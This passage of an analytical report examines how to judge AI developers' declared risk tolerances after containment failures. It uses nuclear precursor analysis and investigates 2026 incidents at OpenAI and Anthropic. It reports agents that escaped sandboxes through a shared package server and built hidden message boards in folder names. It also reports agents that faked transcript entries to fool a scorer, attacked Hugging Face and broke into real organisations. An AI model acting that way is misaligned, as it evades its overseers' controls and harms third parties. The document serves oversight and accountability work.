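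The most recent significant precursor in the NRC's 2024 list was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Analysts combined several faults found on different dates, including damage to the reactor vessel head and a drain that debris might have clogged. They estimated the chance of core damage at about 1 in 170.

The same calculation works for the sandbox. Suppose the developer had reached its estimate of 1 in 10 million by multiplying four numbers:

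- A model tests the boundary in 1 run in 100.
- The download server fails to stop 1 attempt in 10.
- The firewall fails to stop 1 in 400 of the attempts that get past the server.
- 1 escape in 25 becomes serious before staff end the run.

On 20 August a model had tested the boundary and got past the server, so only the last two steps remained. Suppose that, because alerts were slow, 1 escape in 4 would have become serious. The chance that this attempt would end in a serious escape was 1/400 × 1/4, or 1 in 1,600. That is nearly a third of the developer's estimated risk of a serious escape for the entire year. If alerts had worked properly, the chance would have been 1 in 10,000.

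A developer could require staff to escalate any near miss with a conditional probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. Screening should keep the workload manageable. The developer in the example should expect about 200 boundary attempts a year, most of which would stop at the server. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that analysts screened out 141 of the year's 165 event reports at the first stage. They later identified ten precursors, including one for which the operator had filed no report.

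Adding up the risk of precursors is more informative than counting them. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Similarly, many blocked connection attempts might matter less than a single attempt that left only one safeguard in place.

The NRC also assesses risk separately from blame. In 2023 a backup generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The NRC first attributed the failure to deficient performance by the operator, but after a review it accepted that the operator's performance had not been deficient. Its analysts still counted the failure as a precursor for both reactors, because it had put them at greater risk regardless of who was responsible.

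This method needs good risk models and complete reports. The NRC has a risk model for each plant, and the law requires operators to report many kinds of fault. A developer's figure of 1 in 400 for its firewall may be little more than a guess, and an AI clever enough to get past the server may also be unusually good at getting past the firewall. The conditional probability could then be much higher than 1 in 1,600. Even so, a rough calculation on 20 August would have shown that the event deserved more than a closed report.

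### Estimating the risk again from old information

The investigator can now calculate what the estimate should have been at each date, using only what the developer knew by then. The limit for serious escapes was 1 in 2 million runs.

| Information used | Attempts that get out | Escapes that become serious | Serious escapes per run | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original declaration | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 10 million | Yes |
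| From 2 August, alerts take three hours | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 1.6 million | No |
| From 20 August, models can get past the server | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 160,000 | No |
| After the escape, tests show how often models think of the disguise | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8,000 | No |

Slow alerts alone had pushed the risk over the limit almost six weeks before the escape, so the process was at fault even if staff were right to dismiss the blocked request. The figure of 1 in 8,000 comes from tests that nobody had run before September. It shows that the declared number was badly wrong, but not that anyone should have known.

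The investigator may also include facts the developer should have known. One fair test is whether a check that competent developers routinely make would have revealed them. Public information counts too, such as the records of past earthquakes that should have cast doubt on the risk estimate for Fukushima.

Ideally, the people who make these estimates would not know what happened. The investigator could give outside specialists the developer's file as it stood on 10 September, mixed with similar files from sandboxes that never failed. If the specialists rate the failed sandbox no worse than the others, the warning signs were probably less obvious than they seem in hindsight. After a famous incident, it may be impossible to find specialists who don't know the outcome, since most will have read about it.

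### The verdicts

An investigator can then choose among eight verdicts:

| Verdict | What the investigator has to establish | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed-for failure | The declaration covered the event, its conditions held, and the risk was within the limit on the information available. | The dated declaration, clean results on all five checks, and a new estimate from old information |
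| Sound estimate overtaken by new information | The estimate was reasonable until a new fact emerged, and staff had no fair chance to respond before the failure. | The date of the new fact, the date staff learned of it, and what they did next |
| False assumption | A condition on which the estimate depended was untrue at the time. | The list of assumptions and dated configuration records |
| Omitted path | The risk model had no route like the one the AI model took. | Fault trees, red-team reports and a reconstruction of the escape |
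| Safeguard absent | A safeguard that the estimate relied on was missing, switched off or not working properly. | Uptime logs, test results and the part of the estimate that gave credit for the safeguard |
| Warning ignored | Staff had a precursor, a crossed threshold or a colleague's concern before the failure and did not respond adequately. | Dated reports and messages, and records of who read them |
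| Tolerance set too loosely | The developer had no good reason to accept a risk this high. | The reasons for the limit, records of consultation, and the cost of safeguards it rejected |
| Cannot be determined | The evidence fits more than one of these verdicts, and nobody can obtain the records that would decide between them. | A list of the missing records and what each would have settled |

Several of these can be true at once, because they concern different parts of the process. In the example, the developer's assumption about alerts was false, monitoring did not work as the estimate required, the risk model left out disguised requests, and staff ignored a warning. Choosing one "root cause" would leave the other faults in place.

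The investigator should also say what each fault contributed. The model took 40 minutes to find the password, so an alert within ten minutes would probably have let staff stop it before it reached the database. The model would still have escaped, but the event would have been minor. Some faults may contribute nothing. At Sequoyah, for example, the NRC found a minor violation in the operator's maintenance instructions but could not attribute the generator's failure to it.

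A failure doesn't count as allowed for if the developer ignored a warning that could have prevented it. It can count even if the tolerance was set too loosely, since a developer may follow its declaration exactly and still have chosen a limit that it can't defend to the owner of the database.

METR reached a mixed verdict of this kind on Anthropic, although no containment failure was involved. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's August 2026 account of the risks from AI that automates research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. The risk could have been acceptable even if Anthropic was late to recognise a warning.

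### When an unforeseen path is excusable

Developers will often say that nobody could have predicted the path a model took, and the useful way to judge that claim is to describe the path at the level of detail at which a safeguard would have worked. Almost any path can seem foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how much detail the description includes. Nobody may have imagined a request disguised as a particular code package, but anyone could have predicted that a model would find some flaw in the download server. If a second, separate network barrier would have stopped every escape through the server, the developer only needed to foresee that the server might fail.

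The omission is easier to excuse if capable people looked for missing paths and had the time and access to find them, and harder if another company had already published an account of the same path and staff had had time to read it.

A red team's results can also indicate how many routes remain unknown. Suppose a team escapes 40 times by 15 routes, and uses eight of those routes only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next escape will use a new route by dividing the number of routes used once by the total number of escapes, which gives 8/40, or 20%. This assumes that the next escape comes from a similar attacker, and a more capable model would probably find new routes more often. A developer with these results should expect that it has missed some routes. Since it can't know which ones, it should add protection that works against all of them, such as removing every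 password the model could reach.

I would be wrong to excuse the developer merely because its safety case said the list of paths might be incomplete.

### Who investigates, and what they can see

An investigator can't make any of these checks without the developer's records. After OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, METR urged companies to log serious AI agent incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

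METR asks two kinds of questions. The first is about the behaviour itself: which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address that.

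To answer them, investigators would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

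These questions are mainly about why the model behaved as it did. To judge a declared risk, an investigator also needs the safety case, the estimates behind it, the sandbox's change history and the reports that staff closed. A developer may be less willing to hand these over because they could show that its managers were at fault. METR's August 2026 inquiry into the Hugging Face breach did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process, according to the copy of METR's statement posted by beSpacific (2026).

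Air accident investigators are in a much stronger position. Congress has charged the NTSB, an independent federal agency, with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that the agency determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls aviation the gold standard because investigators study the organisational decisions, such as maintenance schedules and training, behind a technical failure. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the US government to examine systemic failures in AI with a view to regulation.

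METR, by contrast, works on terms it agrees with each company, and those terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

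Greater access did not make all the evidence public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot see, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

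Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, particularly when a full account of an escape would help attackers repeat it. The NRC leaves security-related reports out of its precursor programme. For other events, it gives the plant's operator 30 days to comment on the analysis, then decides what to change and publishes the result. An AI regulator could similarly receive the full report and publish a version without the dangerous details. The company could correct mistakes but not block the findings.

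A developer might also argue that investigations will discourage companies from disclosing failures voluntarily. This is plausible, since a company that searches its logs carefully will find more to report, but nobody knows how strong the effect would be. Mandatory reporting would reduce the problem, as would keeping the investigation separate from any lawsuit. American law does this for the NTSB by barring its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. Investigators can also help by treating a promptly reported near miss as evidence that a developer's process works.

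If a developer withholds the record that would settle one of the checks, investigators should mark that check "cannot be determined" and name the missing record. Treating the escape by default as a failure the risk tolerance allowed for would reward the developer for withholding the record.

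## Was OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident inside its declared tolerance?

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not declared how often it would accept such an event, so an investigator has no number to compare the incident with. But OpenAI has published a timeline of what its staff saw and did, which is enough to judge much of its process.

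### From the first message to the disclosure

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must use a given flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Every agent had its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet. Agents installed software through a package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. The server, a copy of the commercial product Artifactory, could download files from outside that network.

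The problems began in training, two months before the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Others got out the same day through a second service, which provided limited web access. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally made public and used them to create a repository on the site. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access.

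On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another unknown flaw to take administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the server to post messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Heavy agent activity continued until the server became unavailable late on 4 July.

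OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, and responders found that agents had administrator access. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and built a replacement. They also reported the flaw to the server's manufacturer. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server. They soon had a new message board, with messages hidden in folder names. On 10 July an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found in a public dataset. The next day agents uploaded files that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run commands. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into a customer's application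 on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used somebody's account on another service that OpenAI does not name.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of the package server's credentials led OpenAI's staff to the evaluation, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. The same day, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

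### What outside researchers found

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

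OpenAI first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack gained the agents nothing. A risk model based only on what was worth stealing would have left out this motive.

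The findings also show that the runs were far from independent. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had faked entries in their own records so that they appeared to run one command while running another. The changes were small, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately use. Both statements could be true if they concern different copies of the record. An investigator would have to find out which copies the agents could alter before relying on any of them for a timeline.

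The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, but the researchers report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions they point out. They took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders.

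The inquiry's scope is a bigger limitation when judging process. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. It excluded the training incidents in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster and OpenAI's investigation process. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The evidence about what staff knew in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

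### Did any declared tolerance cover the attack?

OpenAI has not defended the attack as an accepted risk. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, OpenAI admits that the incident "should never have occurred".

OpenAI's frameworks would not have supported such a defence, because the attack fell below both of their severity thresholds and OpenAI had declared no tolerance for anything smaller. The lower threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The attack injured nobody. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Replacing credentials and rebuilding servers is expensive, but the bill is unlikely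 to approach $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the frameworks' rules on internal use applied. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, but the framework doesn't specify whether scale means the number of users or the amount of activity. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, so the deployment was small by number of users. But the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, which is a large amount of activity.

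A week after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the Preparedness Framework. The promise shows that OpenAI then considered the framework relevant, but does not show whether anyone had applied it to the test beforehand.

The Governance Framework's statement that model execution is sandboxed "with restricted egress by default" was literally true, since OpenAI had restricted the sandbox's outgoing connections and the agents got around the restriction. But after staff saw agents on the internet in late May, the people responsible for that statement had reason to doubt that the restriction worked.

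A declaration like the specimen would have settled more. The agents used other people's credentials and copied private data, so the attack would have counted as at least a serious (band 2) event. The estimates would also have lapsed as soon as staff discovered a usable route out. Staff saw agents on the internet in late May, six weeks before the attack, and the test environment depended on the same package server. Testing would therefore have had to stop then until somebody approved new estimates.

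### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI ran the evaluation without several safeguards it uses in its products. Some, such as filters that block hacking requests, had to be off for the test to work.

That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not have changed the models' scores. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many of its major training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

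According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If so, staff would have had enough time to end the runs. But after the incident, OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this type of behaviour. The early July system might have performed worse, and a fair test would run that version on the old transcripts.

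An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's ordinary security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and responders correctly identified the evaluation, the message board and the misuse of the server, but they let the run continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts might have made more difference in June than another monitor.

Another missing safeguard was the instructions and software controls that surround a model in OpenAI's products. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. In the earlier worked example, a 100-fold reduction would cut the share of runs in which a model tests the boundary from 1% to 0.01%. The result is preliminary, and the agents may behave differently on a message board than in a test. Still, it suggests that an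 attempt rate measured on a public product would badly underestimate the rate in a capability test.

### One server behind two barriers

OpenAI wanted to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. Both restrictions depended on the package server, which had internet access, let many workloads connect with the same credential, and did not isolate its users' activity. An agent that misused the server could get around both restrictions at once.

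Multiplying the probabilities of the two failures would therefore have greatly understated the combined risk. Once agents could communicate, every other step of the attack also became more likely.

In its report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This combination would be very unlikely if the three were independent and each was rare, but by July none of them was rare.

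No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. These conditions reinforced each other, because a persistent agent with an impossible task has the most reason to look for help. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198, so each of the 198 was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as each of the other tasks. A developer that measured boundary testing only on solvable tasks would have greatly underestimated the rate on the full test.

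### What the restart was based on

The decision to resume evaluations on 7 July matters most for a verdict, because by then OpenAI had already dealt with one break-in.

Within two days, responders had removed the shared credential from new research workloads, closed the route the agents had used to become administrators and restricted the requests that agents could make to the server. On 6 July, the rebuilt server rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses. But three blocked attempts are very little evidence, because by the method behind the rule of three, the chance that any one attempt would succeed could still have been as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

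The sandbox failed within about a day of the restart. If it leaked only once a year on average, the chance of a leak on the first day would have been about 0.3%. The restart is a natural place to start counting, so the period wasn't chosen afterwards for convenience. The repair had fixed the known flaw but left a server that the same models could break again almost immediately.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand the importance of communication between agents. But one team had seen board activity and internet access in late May, and the responders on 27 June had also seen the board. That information did not reach the people who decided whether it was safe to resume, which is itself a process failure.

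The events of 26 May were a containment failure in their own right, not just a precursor. Agents left their sandbox, used strangers' credentials and created something on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, and it came from a different research workload. It is unclear whether the team that noticed the internet access knew about the tokens. But both incidents involved the same company, the same type of credential and the same kind of motive, an agent looking for a missing file.

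### An excusable surprise or a process failure?

The best argument for OpenAI is that the agents used several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's manufacturer had known about, and that OpenAI had tested the sandbox before using it. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Staff who have never seen agents organise themselves may reasonably treat a few odd files on a server as a nuisance. OpenAI also contained the July break-in within a day of recognising it and reported the flaw promptly.

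This argument works fairly well for the first escape on 26 May. OpenAI might be criticised for giving agents a shared server with internet access, but it had not yet seen them use one to get out. The argument is much weaker for the July attack. Agents had already got through the same server on 26 May and 26 June using two other flaws, so OpenAI could have foreseen that there might be a third, even though nobody could have named the particular flaw they would use on 8 July. A separate barrier between the server and the internet would have protected against all three, and so would leaving the evaluations off until OpenAI had one.

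The models' ability was no longer a surprise either. By 5 July, agents had already discovered an unknown flaw in commercial software and used it to take over one of OpenAI's servers. The people who approved the restart should have assumed that the models could do this again. When OpenAI disclosed the attack, it wrote that the attack showed "theoretical capabilities" applying in real-world settings, but the server takeover had already shown this.

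In August, OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. It wrote in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, which is compatible with an honest misjudgement. In the summary published the same day, it wrote "should have", which is close to an admission of fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the technical report as showing that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

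Hindsight bias is a real danger, since anyone reading about a scan of the network on 27 June now knows what followed. But the case against the process doesn't depend on interpreting an ambiguous log, because the responders recognised at the time that agents were using the server to communicate and to move through the network. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the company, emphasises the decisions staff made: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do on discovering that agents were coordinating, and how soon to resume. Staff didn't need to know about the flaw to make any of these decisions.

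Of the eight verdicts, "warning ignored" has the strongest support, at least for the period after 27 June. "False assumption" also fits, because the agents were not isolated from one another or the internet. "Safeguard absent" is a less certain fit for the monitors, because it isn't known whether anyone at OpenAI relied on them when judging the test safe. "Allowed-for failure" does not fit, because no declaration covered the event. We cannot determine whether OpenAI set its tolerance too loosely, because it had not set one for failures of this size.

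### The facts that could change the verdict

OpenAI could still show that its staff acted more reasonably than the published record suggests, but its internal documents could also make the incident look worse. The table lists the main gaps in that record.

| Open question | What would favour an excusable surprise | What would favour a process failure |
|---|---|---|
| What did the team that saw internet access in late May do about it? | It reported the access, and a competent reviewer had good grounds to think the cause was limited to one experiment. | It told nobody, or someone closed the report without investigating. |
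| Why did the run continue after 27 June? | Staff had evidence that the server offered no way out of the research network. | Staff had no rule for stopping a run, or felt pressure to finish it. |
| What did OpenAI test before restarting on 7 July? | Capable attackers, including the models themselves, had tried hard to break the rebuilt server and failed. | Staff had checked only that the known flaw was closed. |
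| Why did the monitors not cover these evaluations? | Someone had considered the gap and put another safeguard in its place. | Nobody had noticed the gap, or managers had left it open to save effort. |
| How had OpenAI rated the research model's hacking ability? | Sound tests had placed it below the level that requires stricter safeguards during development. | Nobody had rated it, or the results already suggested a higher level. |

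The last question could determine whether OpenAI broke its own framework. A model with Critical cyber capability needs safeguards while it is still in development, so the exemption for small internal uses would not matter. In the week after the disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the incident signalled Critical capability. OpenAI first announced that it might have such a model on 7 August, referring to Astra. If the research prototype had reached that level in June, the sandbox should have met a much stricter standard. If it reached the level only with the help of hundreds of other agents, a rating based on one agent at a time would have missed it.

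OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signals. The answers to most of these questions would come from that review or from someone with the power to demand the records.

### Did California's AI law require a report?

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Since the attack injured nobody, it would have counted as one mainly if a model had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

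Each part of that definition is open to argument. Agents faked entries in their transcripts to deceive an automated scorer, which may not count as a control or a monitor. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. But agents also forged credentials so that the package server would treat them as administrators, which a lawyer could describe as deceiving a control. Exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet may not involve deception.

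The exception for tests is a little clearer. ExploitGym is meant to provoke hacking, but only of the assigned targets. The California broadcaster KQED explained that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. On that reading, OpenAI could not use the exception for what happened outside the sandbox. It is easier to argue that the catastrophic risk was higher, since OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

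OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly a day after linking it to its agents, well within the 15-day reporting deadline. But if the June takeover of the package server had counted as a critical safety incident by itself, the deadline, counted from the 27 June alert, would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A law that required reports of escapes whether or not a model had deceived anybody might have forced OpenAI to examine the June events more closely before it resumed testing.

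### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

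The alleged breach of internal policies could matter most to an audit, because OpenAI's public frameworks are too vague to show that the test broke a rule. An internal policy might state exactly who had to approve a restart or when staff had to end a run. Evidence that staff disregarded it would be much harder to explain as a surprise.

According to the attorney general, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The larger number suggests that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated lapse, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it without a definition of "lost control" and a count of runs. Eighty failures would be a rate of 1 in 1,000 if there were 80,000 runs, but 1 in 100,000, the specimen's limit for minor escapes, if there were 8 million.

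Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation and the return of money that people lost. His office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and complains that the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

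OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it would work with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards. Similar failures at other companies are relevant to whether OpenAI fell below common practice, but they don't explain why the run continued on 27 June. If such failures were common knowledge, this one was also easier to foresee.

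The case is at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven.

### How foreseeability differs from tolerance

Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable could succeed even if OpenAI had declared a tolerance and stayed within it. Foreseeability depends on whether a reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm, while a tolerance test compares the event with what the company said in advance it would accept.

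Suppose a developer declares a 1 in 100 yearly chance that a model will break into another company's systems. One break-in in ten years may be well within that tolerance, and it was foreseeable because the developer had written down the risk. Suppose the break-in costs the victim $10 million, and a barrier costing $50,000 a year would have prevented it. The expected loss was $100,000 a year, so a reasonable developer would have bought the barrier, and the victim could fairly blame this developer even if the break-in was within its declared tolerance.

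The tests can also disagree in the other direction. A model might cause damage that the declaration ruled out, by a route that capable testers had looked for and missed. That failure would be outside the tolerance, but the developer might not be at fault.

How broadly people describe an event affects whether it seems foreseeable much more than whether it fell inside the declared tolerance. Bonta describes dangerous models in an exploitable environment, which makes the attack sound inevitable, while OpenAI describes agents combining several unknown flaws, which makes it sound almost impossible to predict. A precise declaration of tolerance fixes the description before the event, so neither side can choose one to suit its case.

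OpenAI published no number for this risk but still faces the argument that it foresaw the harm, because Bonta cites nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. Developers may be reluctant to declare a risk for fear that the number would be used against them in court in the same way. But a developer with a careful estimate, a record of the safeguards it considered and proof that it stopped testing when its assumptions failed would at least have evidence that it acted reasonably.

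## What do Anthropic's 2026 failures show about revising a declared risk?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models and corrected a rating for biological and chemical weapons that it had published in February. Failures discovered in the meantime led to both changes.

### Four break-ins during tests

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its test records for something similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic grouped these runs into three incidents, one for each organisation.

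In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden flag, and the prompt said there was no internet access. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environments were connected to the internet.

Claude got into real systems by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. In four runs, Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's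 application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. When Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The July review had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude read the 9.2 million that search flagged. They found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

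### Why three in 141,006 is not a failure rate

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2.1 per 100,000. If the incidents were independent and followed a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. That interval accounts only for chance, not for any mistakes in which events or runs Anthropic counted.

The incidents weren't independent, because one misunderstanding had left all the environments open. Under the specimen declaration, they would count as one event. If serious escapes happened at the declared limit of 1 in 2 million runs, the chance of at least one in 141,006 runs would be about 7%, which is not very surprising. If we wrongly counted the incidents as three independent events, the chance of at least three would be about 1 in 18,000, and the record would seem to refute the limit.

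It is also unclear how many of the runs had internet access. Anthropic describes them as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) takes this to mean that all 141,006 runs had an open connection, but it could also mean that staff couldn't rule one out. If, for example, only 2,000 runs had a connection, Claude broke into a real system in 1 of every 330 runs with a connection, rather than 1 in 23,500.

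Results from UK AISI show how much the opportunity matters. In late July it ran one challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that models took unsanctioned action against real targets in ten of those runs, or 8%. That is about 1,900 times the share of runs with a break-in in Anthropic's review. The tests differed in other ways, and AISI counted attempts as well as successes, so the comparison doesn't show that one sandbox was worse. But any model will look restrained if the review includes many runs in which it had no way out of the sandbox.

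Anthropic's incident count covers only break-ins, but a model that loads a public page from a sealed sandbox has also escaped. Such escapes could be much more common than break-ins. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that models in recent internal tests had used various sandbox misconfigurations without compromising any outside system.

The wider search shows how easily the choice of denominator could mislead. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, compared with 1 in 47,000 for the July review. The apparent risk falls by a factor of about 2,600 even though Anthropic had found one more incident. The larger collection includes tests unrelated to hacking. It also includes logs from subagents, so a single run may have produced several transcripts.

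Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked for some of the missing facts in a letter of 2 September. He called Anthropic's answers to an earlier letter insufficient and repeated several questions:

- What period, models and types of test do the 141,006 runs cover, and can Anthropic confirm that the three incidents were the only ones?
- How many times in the past year has a model used inside the company acted outside its container?
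- Had anybody warned Anthropic that it was at risk of such an incident?
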